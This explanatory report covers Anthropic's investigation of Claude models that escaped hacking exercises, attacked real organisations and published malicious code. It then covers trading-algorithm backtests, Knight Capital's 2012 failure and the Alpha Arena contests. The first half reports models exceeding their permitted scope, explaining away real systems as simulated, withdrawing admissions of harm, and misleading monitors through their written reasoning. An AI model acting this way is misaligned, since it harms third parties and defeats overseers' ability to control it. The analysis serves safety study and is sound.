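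Anthropic attributes the gap between the two percentages to biased reasoning, and much of it probably is bias. But the copies had not read Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access, and anyone who trusted that assurance would have called fewer of the results real. The copies were also answering a direct question, while the original Mythos 5 was commenting unprompted as it worked. This second difference matters little, because even among the results on which Mythos 5 took a view, it called only about 1.5% real.

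Another experiment avoids this problem by keeping the original instructions. It used *resampling*, in which researchers return to a chosen point in a run, edit what the model has just seen, and let it continue many times. They chose a point shortly before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package and added details, such as security certificates, that made the system look either more real or more fake. Signs of a real system raised the share of replays in which the model remarked that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays whether the added details made the system look real or fake. In one replay it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

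So realistic details changed what the model said far more than what it did. Mythos 5 consistently abandoned its original plan only when the researchers inserted an unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet and was not a replica. With that line, it never uploaded the package by the route it had chosen, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This is a good sign about the model's limits but of little practical comfort, because systems outside a contest aren't labeled as real.

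The researchers also asked the model about its situation at many points in the recorded run. Soon after it settled on the plan, the model acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, although the evidence of a real internet had been growing. When the model admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back in only 7% of cases. In 56% it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It admitted possible harm about twice as often (27% versus 13%) when the researchers described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

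Answers like these varied with the wording of the question, so they are weak evidence of what the model believed. Anthropic also used tools designed to translate a model's internal activity into words. The tools' output indicated a real environment in 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulated one. These tools can produce unfounded explanations, and Anthropic considers this result inconclusive.

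### How long a reminder lasts

In another set of replays, the researchers inserted a message from the user saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when this reminder was the last thing it read before acting. It stopped in 55% if it had taken one turn since the reminder, 45% after two turns, and 40% after three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model's own recent activity outweighs an instruction, and it found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

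This casts some doubt on Anthropic's suggestion in July that Claude would probably have stayed offline if the instructions had set out the scope. In a run of 1,900 actions, most of the actions come long after the opening instructions. But the replays started when the model was already close to harmful action, so the experiment did not test whether a rule given at the outset would have kept it from choosing that course.

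### Treating whatever is reachable as part of the exercise

Opus 4.7 usually recognized that its target was a real company, saying so in 89% of its answers when asked. When asked whether it was authorized to access the site, it said yes in 75% of its answers. It assumed that the site was part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the exercise network and the name matched. When the researchers asked who had given permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it did not have permission.

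In the replays, Opus 4.7 acted on the real site much less often when it was told that access was not permitted. It took some action on the site in about 69% of replays from the original record. Adding a registration record that showed an established business hardly changed this rate (67%). A notice on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining activity was reading without changing anything. An explicit ban from the user reduced the rate to zero.

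The other models made similar assumptions. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it described the systems it was attacking as part of the exercise, and its reasoning never addressed whether it had permission. The research model assumed that its target's neighbors belonged to other contestants. Such assumptions are sensible and harmless in a properly sealed CTF, so a score there cannot show that a model habitually makes them.

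The research model was also more likely to give up when it had a legitimate way to do so early on. The researchers edited its instructions to say that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In replays that began earlier, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. In replays that began later, while it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. The early Opus 4.6 looked for other targets only after its attempt to quit had failed. An organizer can easily omit the option to quit or fail to notice that it is broken.

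### Anthropic's revised explanation

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, called the incidents a failure of both operational security and alignment. The September assessment found two faults in the models: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence to justify continuing) and recklessness (a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task). Anthropic conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on Claude's statements about its own beliefs.

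The July report also presented the research model's decision to stop as a hopeful sign, because it was the newest of the three models described. But in replays from the point where it had recognized the real company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to be more likely than not to stop, and it might never stop if its decisions were strongly correlated.

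The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the problem lies in the supply of evaluations, not in four independent model failures, because one partner built all four evaluations. This correctly explains how Claude got online, and Anthropic agrees that a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents. But it does not explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognizing a real company while the research model stopped, or why Mythos 5 did worse things in AISI's test, where nobody had left the network open by mistake. The September explanation fits the evidence better, though the operational failure is still part of the cause.

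Anthropic also qualifies its criticism of the models. It says they pursued only the flag in its four incidents. It considers the behavior seen in those incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out an attack.

### Newer models in the same situations

Anthropic replayed the three main records with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, starting just before the original model did something harmful. The table gives the approximate share of replays in which each model did not take the harmful step on its next turn.

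| Record replayed | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model and its target's neighbors | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 and the real company | 17% | just under 50% | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 did much better than the original models in all three situations. Opus 5 did much better in two, but nearly always went ahead in the research model's situation. Each replay covers only one turn and continues a course of action that another model had begun, so the replays don't show whether either newer model would have got into the situation itself.

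Anthropic built simulated scenarios from scratch using an automated auditor, an AI system that sets up a scenario, plays the other parts and tries to draw out bad behavior. One scenario was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, on an imitation of the internet. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

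The main weakness of this test is that the environment is in fact simulated, so a model that says so is correct. In 76% of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but explained away the people as bots or actors. The newer models did severe harm only after saying that the environment was simulated. The test cannot distinguish a model that behaves badly because it has correctly recognized a simulation, and might be harmless outside one, from a model that calls its surroundings simulated whenever this suits the task. The second kind would be dangerous, as Mythos 5 was in July. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and notes that some clues were easy to spot, such as messages from supposed humans that read as if a language model had written them.

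The ranking of the models is another reason for caution. Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs, did severe harm in 22% of the simulated runs, less often than either newer model. Opus 4.6 did so in 21%. The results therefore support the claim that Mythos 5 was unusually bad, but not that models improved steadily from one generation to the next. Anthropic has reservations about using the test to rank models precisely.

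A second set of scenarios looked for the same recklessness in ordinary programming work. The models got tasks in software engineering, data engineering and system administration that they could not finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. These are Anthropic's own figures, although it describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to do this. The behavior is evidently not confined to hacking exercises or to one model.

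XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether its successors behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. Test awareness could worsen a model's behavior if it thinks it is playing a game in which nothing is real, or improve it if the model suspects that someone is testing its conduct. If the newer models behaved better because they suspected a test, much of the improvement could disappear outside it.

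### Training in simulations as a possible cause

Models like Claude train on huge numbers of tasks, many of them in simulations. A model that has nearly always been in a simulation may come to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Anthropic offers this as a possible explanation, and it found some examples of this reasoning in its training records. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest to an imitation website or application and justified it by reasoning that nothing was real. In one case it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, noting that this might be financial misuse but that it was in a sandbox anyway.

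Most of these episodes came from a small group of tasks, and in some of those a fault made the intended solution unavailable. The model then tried whatever else might work, including making up data and guessing large numbers of passwords. Nobody gets hurt in a simulation, so a training system that checks only the final result does not penalize these methods.

The evidence does not show that training rewarded the use of this excuse. In the affected kinds of task, Mythos 5's rate of using it fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late. Opus 5 had a higher rate late in its training (0.21%), yet it reasoned with much less bias in later tests. Such comparisons are rough because the mix of tasks differed between models, but there is no simple relation between how often a model used the excuse in training and how it behaved afterward.

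There is better evidence about a few training tasks that Anthropic left out. It had prepared them to teach appropriate limits, for example by giving the model an impossible task and rewarding it only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and another without them. Employees found the version without them much more usable, its scores on alignment tests were only slightly worse, and Anthropic chose it for release. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

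A later experiment supports that judgment. The researchers took a version of Mythos 5 saved partway through training and continued training it on a wider range of these tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the median score was 6 for the saved version, 4 for the Mythos 5 that Anthropic released, and 2 for the version trained on the extra tasks. The test used 12 simulated scenarios, so it shares the weakness of the other simulations, but it compares two models trained from the same starting point.

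Faulty training tasks may also have contributed. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as being broken or open to reward hacking. It later trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that invite reward hacking, and in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, that model carried out the attack in 38% of runs. The ordinary Claude models never did. This shows that such training can produce the behavior, but not that it caused the real incidents.

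### What the audits missed

Anthropic audits every model for misbehavior before release, but it says these audits did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and that had no solution within its scope. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the intrusions either, and the January incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

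Anthropic has since added such exercises to its audits and set rules for outside testers who use models with reduced safeguards. Testers should keep the internet off by default, check that each exercise has a solution, and monitor runs live. They should also state the scope in every set of instructions and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than facts ("You do not have internet access"). An order still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas a false statement of fact gives the model a reason to treat the real internet as fake.

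### Whether released products would have done the same

In response to worries about its products, Anthropic says they have safeguards that the test models lacked. It ran the filters that screen its public models for hacking on records of the three main incidents and found that the filters would have blocked all three almost immediately. Auto mode, a Claude Code feature that checks each action before it happens, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

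This is good evidence that a customer could not easily repeat these attacks with a public model, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch an agent exceeding its scope. The hacking filters responded within the first few thousand words, probably because the instructions openly described an attack, so they would have ended the exercise before the agent could go astray. An agent that oversteps during routine programming work, as several models did in the sandbox scenarios, might give the filters much less to detect. The reply also doesn't cover every customer, because Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without the hacking filters. In August the company said it was preparing separate rules for them.

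Another monitor, which reviews records after the fact, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the actions, results and user messages, the monitor flagged about 50%. OpenAI's main lesson from its own incident was to monitor models' written reasoning, but this result shows that the reasoning can also mislead a monitor. The same weakness could have affected the search of 481 million transcripts, in which Claude did the reviewing, although that search found the Mythos 5 incident again.

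### Outside review

Nearly all the evidence about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which has published the full Mythos 5 record so that others can check that part of its analysis. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Under the agreement, METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own staff.

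On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes explain that they based it solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, without wider access, and that the company could have vetoed publication. The review is therefore not a report on the incidents, and it provides no independent check on the replay experiments or the search for further incidents. AISI intends to have METR review its incident too. Irregular was conducting its own investigation when the first three incidents became public, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

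## Trading algorithms from backtest to live market

Traders judged programs by their results in closed settings long before anyone entered a language model in a hacking contest, and they have better records of how those programs performed afterward. Their usual test is a *backtest*, a simulation of a strategy on past market data. For each day in turn, the simulator gives the strategy the prices and news up to that point, fills its orders at recorded prices, deducts trading costs and updates the value of an imaginary portfolio.

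Simulated trading contests test many entrants, some by replaying past prices and others by using live prices with imaginary money. Replaying the past lets the organizer rerun the same test for every new entrant, but it risks giving an advantage to those who know what happened. Nobody can know live prices in advance, but each trading day happens only once, so later entrants can't face the same test.

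Organizers and researchers often rank strategies by the *Sharpe ratio*, which compares a strategy's return with its risk:

Sharpe ratio = (average excess return ÷ standard deviation of excess returns) × √q

The excess return is what the strategy earns above a safe asset such as a Treasury bill, and q is the number of returns per year. A strategy that beats Treasury bills by an average of 0.04% a day, with a daily standard deviation of 1%, has a ratio of 0.04 × √252, or about 0.63.

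### The best of many tries

A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio varies by chance. Over one year, the measured ratio roughly follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a single unskilled strategy rarely reaches 2.

Researchers seldom test a single strategy, however. A popular rule is to hold a stock whenever its average price over a short period exceeds its average over a longer one. Every pair of periods gives a different version of the rule, and a computer can try thousands. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, calculate how good the best of N unskilled versions will look on average:

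E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For N = 100, the two points are Z⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 and Z⁻¹(0.99632) = 2.680, so

E[max] ≈ 0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680 ≈ 2.53

In a one-year backtest of 100 worthless strategies, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.5 on average, because it will lie about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. That ratio would impress most investors, but the strategy's expected ratio in the following year is zero. With only ten strategies, the expected best ratio is 1.57.

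A longer backtest helps, because the expected maximum is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years. With five years of data, a researcher can try about 45 versions before the best worthless one is expected to reach a ratio of 1. The formula assumes independent tries, so a hundred slight variations on one rule count as far fewer than a hundred.

If a researcher tests every version of a strategy on the data held back for a final check, that data becomes part of the search and no longer protects against overfitting. A contest can also make a strategy look better than it is, even if each entrant submits only one, because the organizer announces the best of many results. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) offers a correction that raises the standard a strategy must meet as the number of tries grows, but it works only if the researcher discloses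 that number.

### What happened to 888 algorithms

Quantopian ran a website where anyone could write a trading algorithm and backtest it. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 algorithms from the site with their performance on later market data. Each algorithm had at least six months of this data, none of which had been used to design it.

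The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below about 0.16. Picking algorithms by this ratio would have worked little better than picking at random. Measures of risk, such as volatility and the largest fall from a peak, predicted later performance better than the Sharpe ratio did. A machine-learning model that combined many features of a backtest explained 17% of the variation.

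The correlation is weak partly because of noise. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of about 1.4, so even a backtest that measured skill perfectly would have predicted performance over such short periods poorly. Noise less easily explains why algorithms fell further short of their backtests the more often their authors had backtested them. The formula for the best of N tries predicts this pattern, though authors who ran many backtests may have differed from the others in other ways.

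Professional strategies also lost much of their apparent advantage in live trading. Alpha Architect (2018) summarizes a study of about 215 strategies from 17 investment banks, with backtests averaging 10.7 years and live records averaging 4.6 years. Sharpe ratios fell by at least half in every asset class, because returns fell rather than because risk rose. Only 18 of the strategies matched or beat their backtests. In both studies, backtests predicted a strategy's volatility better than its returns.

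### Language models that remember the test period

Language models create a backtesting problem that older trading programs did not have. Text from 2023 includes explanations of why particular stocks rose or fell in 2022. If a researcher backtests a model trained on that text on 2022, it may recall the outcome instead of predicting it.

Several experiments have found that language models remember market movements from their training period. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 stock index with less than 1% error for dates within its training period, but made much larger errors for later dates. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the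 real movements. For dates after its training data ended, the measured correlation was 0.25, and the true correlation could have been zero.

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a model's memory of its training data inflates trading profits. They ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, over a half-year period in 2021 and another in 2024. The market rose by nearly the same amount in both, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024, but the agents' returns were 50 to 72% lower in 2024 than in 2021, and their Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62% lower.

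This comparison is less conclusive than it looks. All five agents used the same model in the same two periods, so they are closer to one observation than to five, and half a year is too short to measure a Sharpe ratio well. In another test, the researchers altered the prices, news and indicators given to the agents, and 69 to 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. The agents may have been reciting what they remembered, or they may have ignored their inputs for some other reason.

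The usual precautions are to test only on dates after the model's stated cutoff, instruct the model to answer as if it were the past, or ask it what it knows. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) finds weaknesses in these precautions. A stated cutoff describes the training data, not what the model retained from it. In one example, GPT-5 denied knowing a historical value and then gave it correctly. Hiding company names and dates, as Wang did in half of the design, makes recall less likely but can't rule it out.

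Timing errors in the simulator can also leak future information into a backtest, even when the model has memorized none of it. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a stock for a day after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. When the simulator matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the rule was trading on them at prices set before they were published. With the correct publication times and trades at the next opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

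### Longer and broader retests

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) retested two published trading agents, FinMem and FinAgent. The original tests had covered about six months and five or six stocks, mostly of well-known companies. The FinMem paper had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla. When retested on the same stock and months, FinMem scored 0.93 with one model and 0.40 with another. Both versions did better than holding Tesla, which lost money, but neither consistently did better than holding the other three stocks.

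The researchers then extended the test to the years 2004 to 2024 and chose stocks systematically from past members of the S&P 500, including companies that have since been delisted. A test that uses only today's large companies favors any strategy that buys stocks, because those companies are known to have succeeded. The table gives Sharpe ratios from this broader test.

| Strategy | Stocks chosen at random | Stocks chosen for recent gains | Years when the market rose at least 20% | Years when it fell at least 20% |
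|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.25 | 0.03 | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Buying and holding did better than the agents in every column. FinAgent did earn the highest average annual return on stocks chosen for recent gains, 14% against 10% for buying and holding, but its results were uneven, so its Sharpe ratio was low. The agents lost to buying and holding even though GPT-4o's training data probably covered most of these years, which should have helped them.

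Wang's retest used newer models and replayed three periods in the US market: the crash and rebound of 2020, the decline of 2022, and the rise of 2026 up to November. Six models made 91 runs. Wang measured each run's *alpha*, the return that remains after subtracting what its exposure to the whole market and to common types of stock would have earned. No run had a statistically significant alpha. A single run would have needed an alpha of about 14% a year to reach significance, so the average over all runs is better evidence. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

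The individual stocks the agents picked did no better than random stocks from the same sector. The agents bought shares in companies with good news, yet did just as well when Wang removed the news or replaced it with another company's. In 2020 they had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point, and only 42% after most of the recovery.

These two retests found different behavior in falling markets. FinMem and FinAgent took too much risk, while Wang's agents lost less than the market because they held so much cash. The agents and models differed, so neither behavior is a fixed trait of language models. Wang also tested only small and mid-size models, so we don't know whether the strongest ones available in late 2026 would do better.

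Wang's results also show how unreliable a single run is. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. A contest that runs each model once could easily rank them in the wrong order.

Much of the published research could not detect these problems. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) examined 91 papers, of which 75 reported a trading test. Half of those tests deducted no trading costs, and the median test lasted 12 months. In 51 papers the test period might have overlapped the model's training data, and 50 of those had no control for it. Among the 13 papers that gave a usable Sharpe ratio in their abstract or conclusion, the median was 2.0. The best of about 25 worthless strategies would be expected to reach that ratio by chance over one year.

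Only 17 of the 75 papers reported how many strategies or settings the researchers had tried, or adjusted their results for that search. Another 13 gave a count, but only of repeated runs of one strategy. Zhang's audit covered a single collection of papers, language models coded them, and Zhang sells research tools in this field. But a script checked every supporting quotation against the papers, and Zhang published the data and reported that the evidence did not support three of the five hypotheses. The audit shows that most of the published tests would not have revealed a failing strategy, though it doesn't show that the strategies fail.

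### Prices that react to the trader

A backtest uses recorded prices, which do not move when the strategy trades. In a real market, a large purchase uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the price up. Wang's benchmark charges for this *market impact* with a common approximation:

impact cost = daily volatility × √(order size ÷ average daily volume)

If a stock's price typically moves 2% a day and investors trade $1 billion of it daily, a $10,000 order costs about 0.006% in market impact, or 63 cents, and a $10 million order costs 0.2%, or $20,000. A strategy that gains 0.1% per trade before impact would make money with the small order and lose money with the large one, but a backtest that ignored impact would show the same percentage profit for both.

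Charging simulated trades for their market impact corrects only part of a backtest, because the recorded prices still continue as though the trades had never happened. The backtest therefore can't reproduce the feedback loop that can occur in a live market, where an agent that buys heavily may push the price up, interpret the rise as a trend and buy more.

A backtest also leaves out other traders' responses. Once a profitable pattern becomes known, others trade on it and reduce the profit. Quantpedia, a company that sells research on trading strategies, cites a study by McLean and Pontiff in which returns from published patterns were 26% lower outside the original sample and 58% lower after publication. The 26% drop includes the effect of selecting patterns that had done well by luck, and the further drop probably came mostly from investors trading on the research.

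Language-model agents may compete with each other in the same way. In Wang's study, the five models that regularly traded all favored stocks with good news. If thousands of people ran such agents, many of the agents would try to buy the same shares at the same opening, and backtesting each one separately would miss their combined effect on the price. A rival could also study one agent's habits and trade against them, much as game players have trained opponents to beat a particular program. Contests with real money, such as Alpha Arena, expose agents to live prices and rivals, but the agents' small accounts barely move the market.

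### Knight Capital on August 1, 2012

Backtests estimate whether a strategy will make money. A trading program can also cause a disaster without making any forecast, as happened at Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission detailed the failure in a settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

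The program, called SMARS, carried out customers' orders and did not choose investments. It split each order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until the customer had the requested number of shares. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in SMARS so that customers could use a New York Stock Exchange program starting on August 1.

The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the order marker that had once switched Power Peg on. Power Peg had counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

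Knight ran SMARS on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. Nobody checked the installation. On August 1, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Even a perfect test of the new code could not have revealed this problem, because the eighth server was not running it.

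SMARS made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and about $3.15 billion in unwanted sales, and lost over $460 million.

The trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Other investors paid higher or lower prices than they otherwise would have.

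This was a failure of conduct, whether the stocks later rose or fell, because SMARS traded far more shares than the customer orders authorized. Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, it had no effective barrier to stop it from taking actions it didn't have permission to take, though unlike them it was not pursuing a goal of its own.

Before the market opened, Knight's internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Once the trouble started, staff tried to find the cause while SMARS stayed connected to the market. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

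Several limits were missing or ineffective:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving SMARS with the customer orders that had come in.
- Knight had no procedure for shutting SMARS down if it behaved abnormally.
- A cap on prices did not apply to these 212 orders, because customers had placed them before the market opened.
- The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders.
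- The main risk monitor depended on people watching it. It sent no alerts, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

At the average pace of that morning, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about one second.

### Limits on damage

The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to have controls that stop certain orders before they reach an exchange. The controls must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit, orders whose price or size is clearly wrong, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

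Such controls do not have to predict what a trading program will do. A limit rejects any order that would push the total too high, whether the cause is old code, a bad forecast or a language model that has misread the news. If Knight had set a limit that stopped SMARS when unwanted positions reached $100 million, SMARS would have reached it in about 40 seconds at its average pace. If losses had grown in proportion to those positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million.

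An instruction to the agent is a weaker safeguard than a broker's limit, which holds even if the agent ignores its instructions, provided that every order has to pass through it. Wang found that adding a rule to keep 30% in cash when the market was uncertain or falling reduced the share of money that GPT-5.6 Luna held in stocks in all six pairs of runs, by 30 percentage points on average. The largest fall in the portfolio's value also shrank by 9 points. These results are encouraging, but by the formula for clean records, six successes out of six are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%.

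A large broker needs to hold large positions in ordinary business, so a dollar limit low enough to stop every error early would also block legitimate trades. A program can also lose money up to the limit repeatedly if someone keeps resetting it. Limits on size also miss misconduct that doesn't depend on size. Many of Knight's unintended orders sold shares it neither owned nor had arranged to borrow, which broke a separate rule that applies at any volume. Money is easy to count, but an agent on a computer network can do serious harm with one command, and no equivalent of a dollar limit would catch it.

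The rule also has to be built into firms' trading systems. It had been in force for months when Knight's system failed, and Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. The staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, and had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that fault but did not look for others like it. In October 2013, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

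## Language models given real money

Alpha Arena, a contest that the American startup Nof1 began in October 2025, combines the rules of a closed competition with a live market. Nof1 decides how much money each language model gets, what it may trade and what instructions it receives, but doesn't control prices or the people and programs on the other side of each trade. The models pay real fees, and they can't recall the outcome from their training data, as they could in a backtest.

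### Six models with $10,000 each

The first season lasted 17 days. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that six models each received $10,000 to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These futures are contracts for betting that a price will rise or fall. Every two or three minutes, each model received recent prices, trading volumes, some common indicators and the state of its account. It could then bet on a rise, bet on a fall, hold, or close a position. All six had the same instructions and data. They got no news and no record of their past decisions, and nobody intervened.

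The contracts allowed leverage, or bets larger than the account. On October 19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had $10,259 and took a position of about $67,000 in bitcoin, 6.5 times as much. Over the next 16 hours bitcoin rose by 2.6%, and the position gained $1,756, or 17% of the account. Claude had set an automatic exit that would have limited its loss to about $1,000 if the price had fallen by 1.5%. It reviewed the position 443 times and kept to its plan until the price reached its target.

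Four of six models lost money in a crypto trading contest. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* and ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* both report final results, but their accounts differ on the four losing models.

| Model | Final balance (Protos) | Final balance (ForkLog) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,232 | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | $10,489 |
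| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | $5,799 |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | $4,208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | $5,445 |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | $4,126 |

ForkLog relied on a post by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and noted that the contest's website showed worse results. Protos's figures are probably the final ones, because they match the percentages in Sina's later review of both seasons, *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). By Protos's figures, the six models together lost 28% of their money.

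Qwen won with 43 trades and paid $1,654 in fees, while Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331. Fees depend on trade size, so Qwen's average trade was probably about seven times as large as Gemini's. In a contest this short, an entrant that makes very large bets is likely to finish near the top or bottom, whether or not it has any skill.

### Eight models in US technology stocks

Nof1 held its next contests, called Season 1.5, in late November and early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track the prices of six technology companies and the Nasdaq index. Each model entered four contests with $10,000 in each, for a total of $320,000 across all eight models. One contest had basic instructions, another required strict limits on losses, a third showed each model its rivals' balances and ranks, and the fourth allowed maximum leverage.

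Bloomberg reported the results in May 2026, in an article that ThinkAdvisor republished. Six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of the money. The best result was a 34.6% gain by Grok 4.20 in the contest that showed the rivals' standings. Sina reports that it gained 12.1% over all four contests, so its average in the other three was about 4.6%. The model started each contest with the same amount of money but different instructions, and with only one run of each, we can't tell whether the instructions or luck made the difference.

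Azhang concluded that handing a language model money and leaving it alone is "not a thing yet". He thinks models are good at research and at choosing tools, but don't know how to weigh the many things that move a stock. They therefore trade at the wrong times, in the wrong amounts and too often.

As of late November 2026, Nof1 had not started a second full season. It plans a longer contest in which models can search the web and think for longer, and it plans to add simple comparison strategies such as buying and holding. The first season had no such comparison, so it is hard to separate a model's skill from market movements.

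### Luck, instructions and repeated runs

On October 27, a week before the first season ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. *Zero alpha* (Ross, 2025) compared these gains with those of a simulated trader that made random bets on the same coins, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. The random trader did as well as the best model about 10% of the time.

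Alpha Arena had six entrants. The best of six random traders would do at least as well as the contest's midway leader about 47% of the time if they traded independently, and somewhat less often if their bets on the same few coins succeeded or failed together. The leader's result was therefore little evidence of skill. A few days later the market turned and most of the gains disappeared.

The Sharpe ratio would not have helped, because over 17 days the annualized ratio of a strategy with no skill has a standard deviation of about 4.6. Even a measured ratio of 4 would have been unremarkable. The losses are also too weak as evidence to establish that GPT-5 trades worse than Claude, though neither model showed any sign of being able to trade well. During the season, Nof1 said that it did not expect any model to do well, that early successes might be luck, and that the rankings had changed between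 its trial runs.

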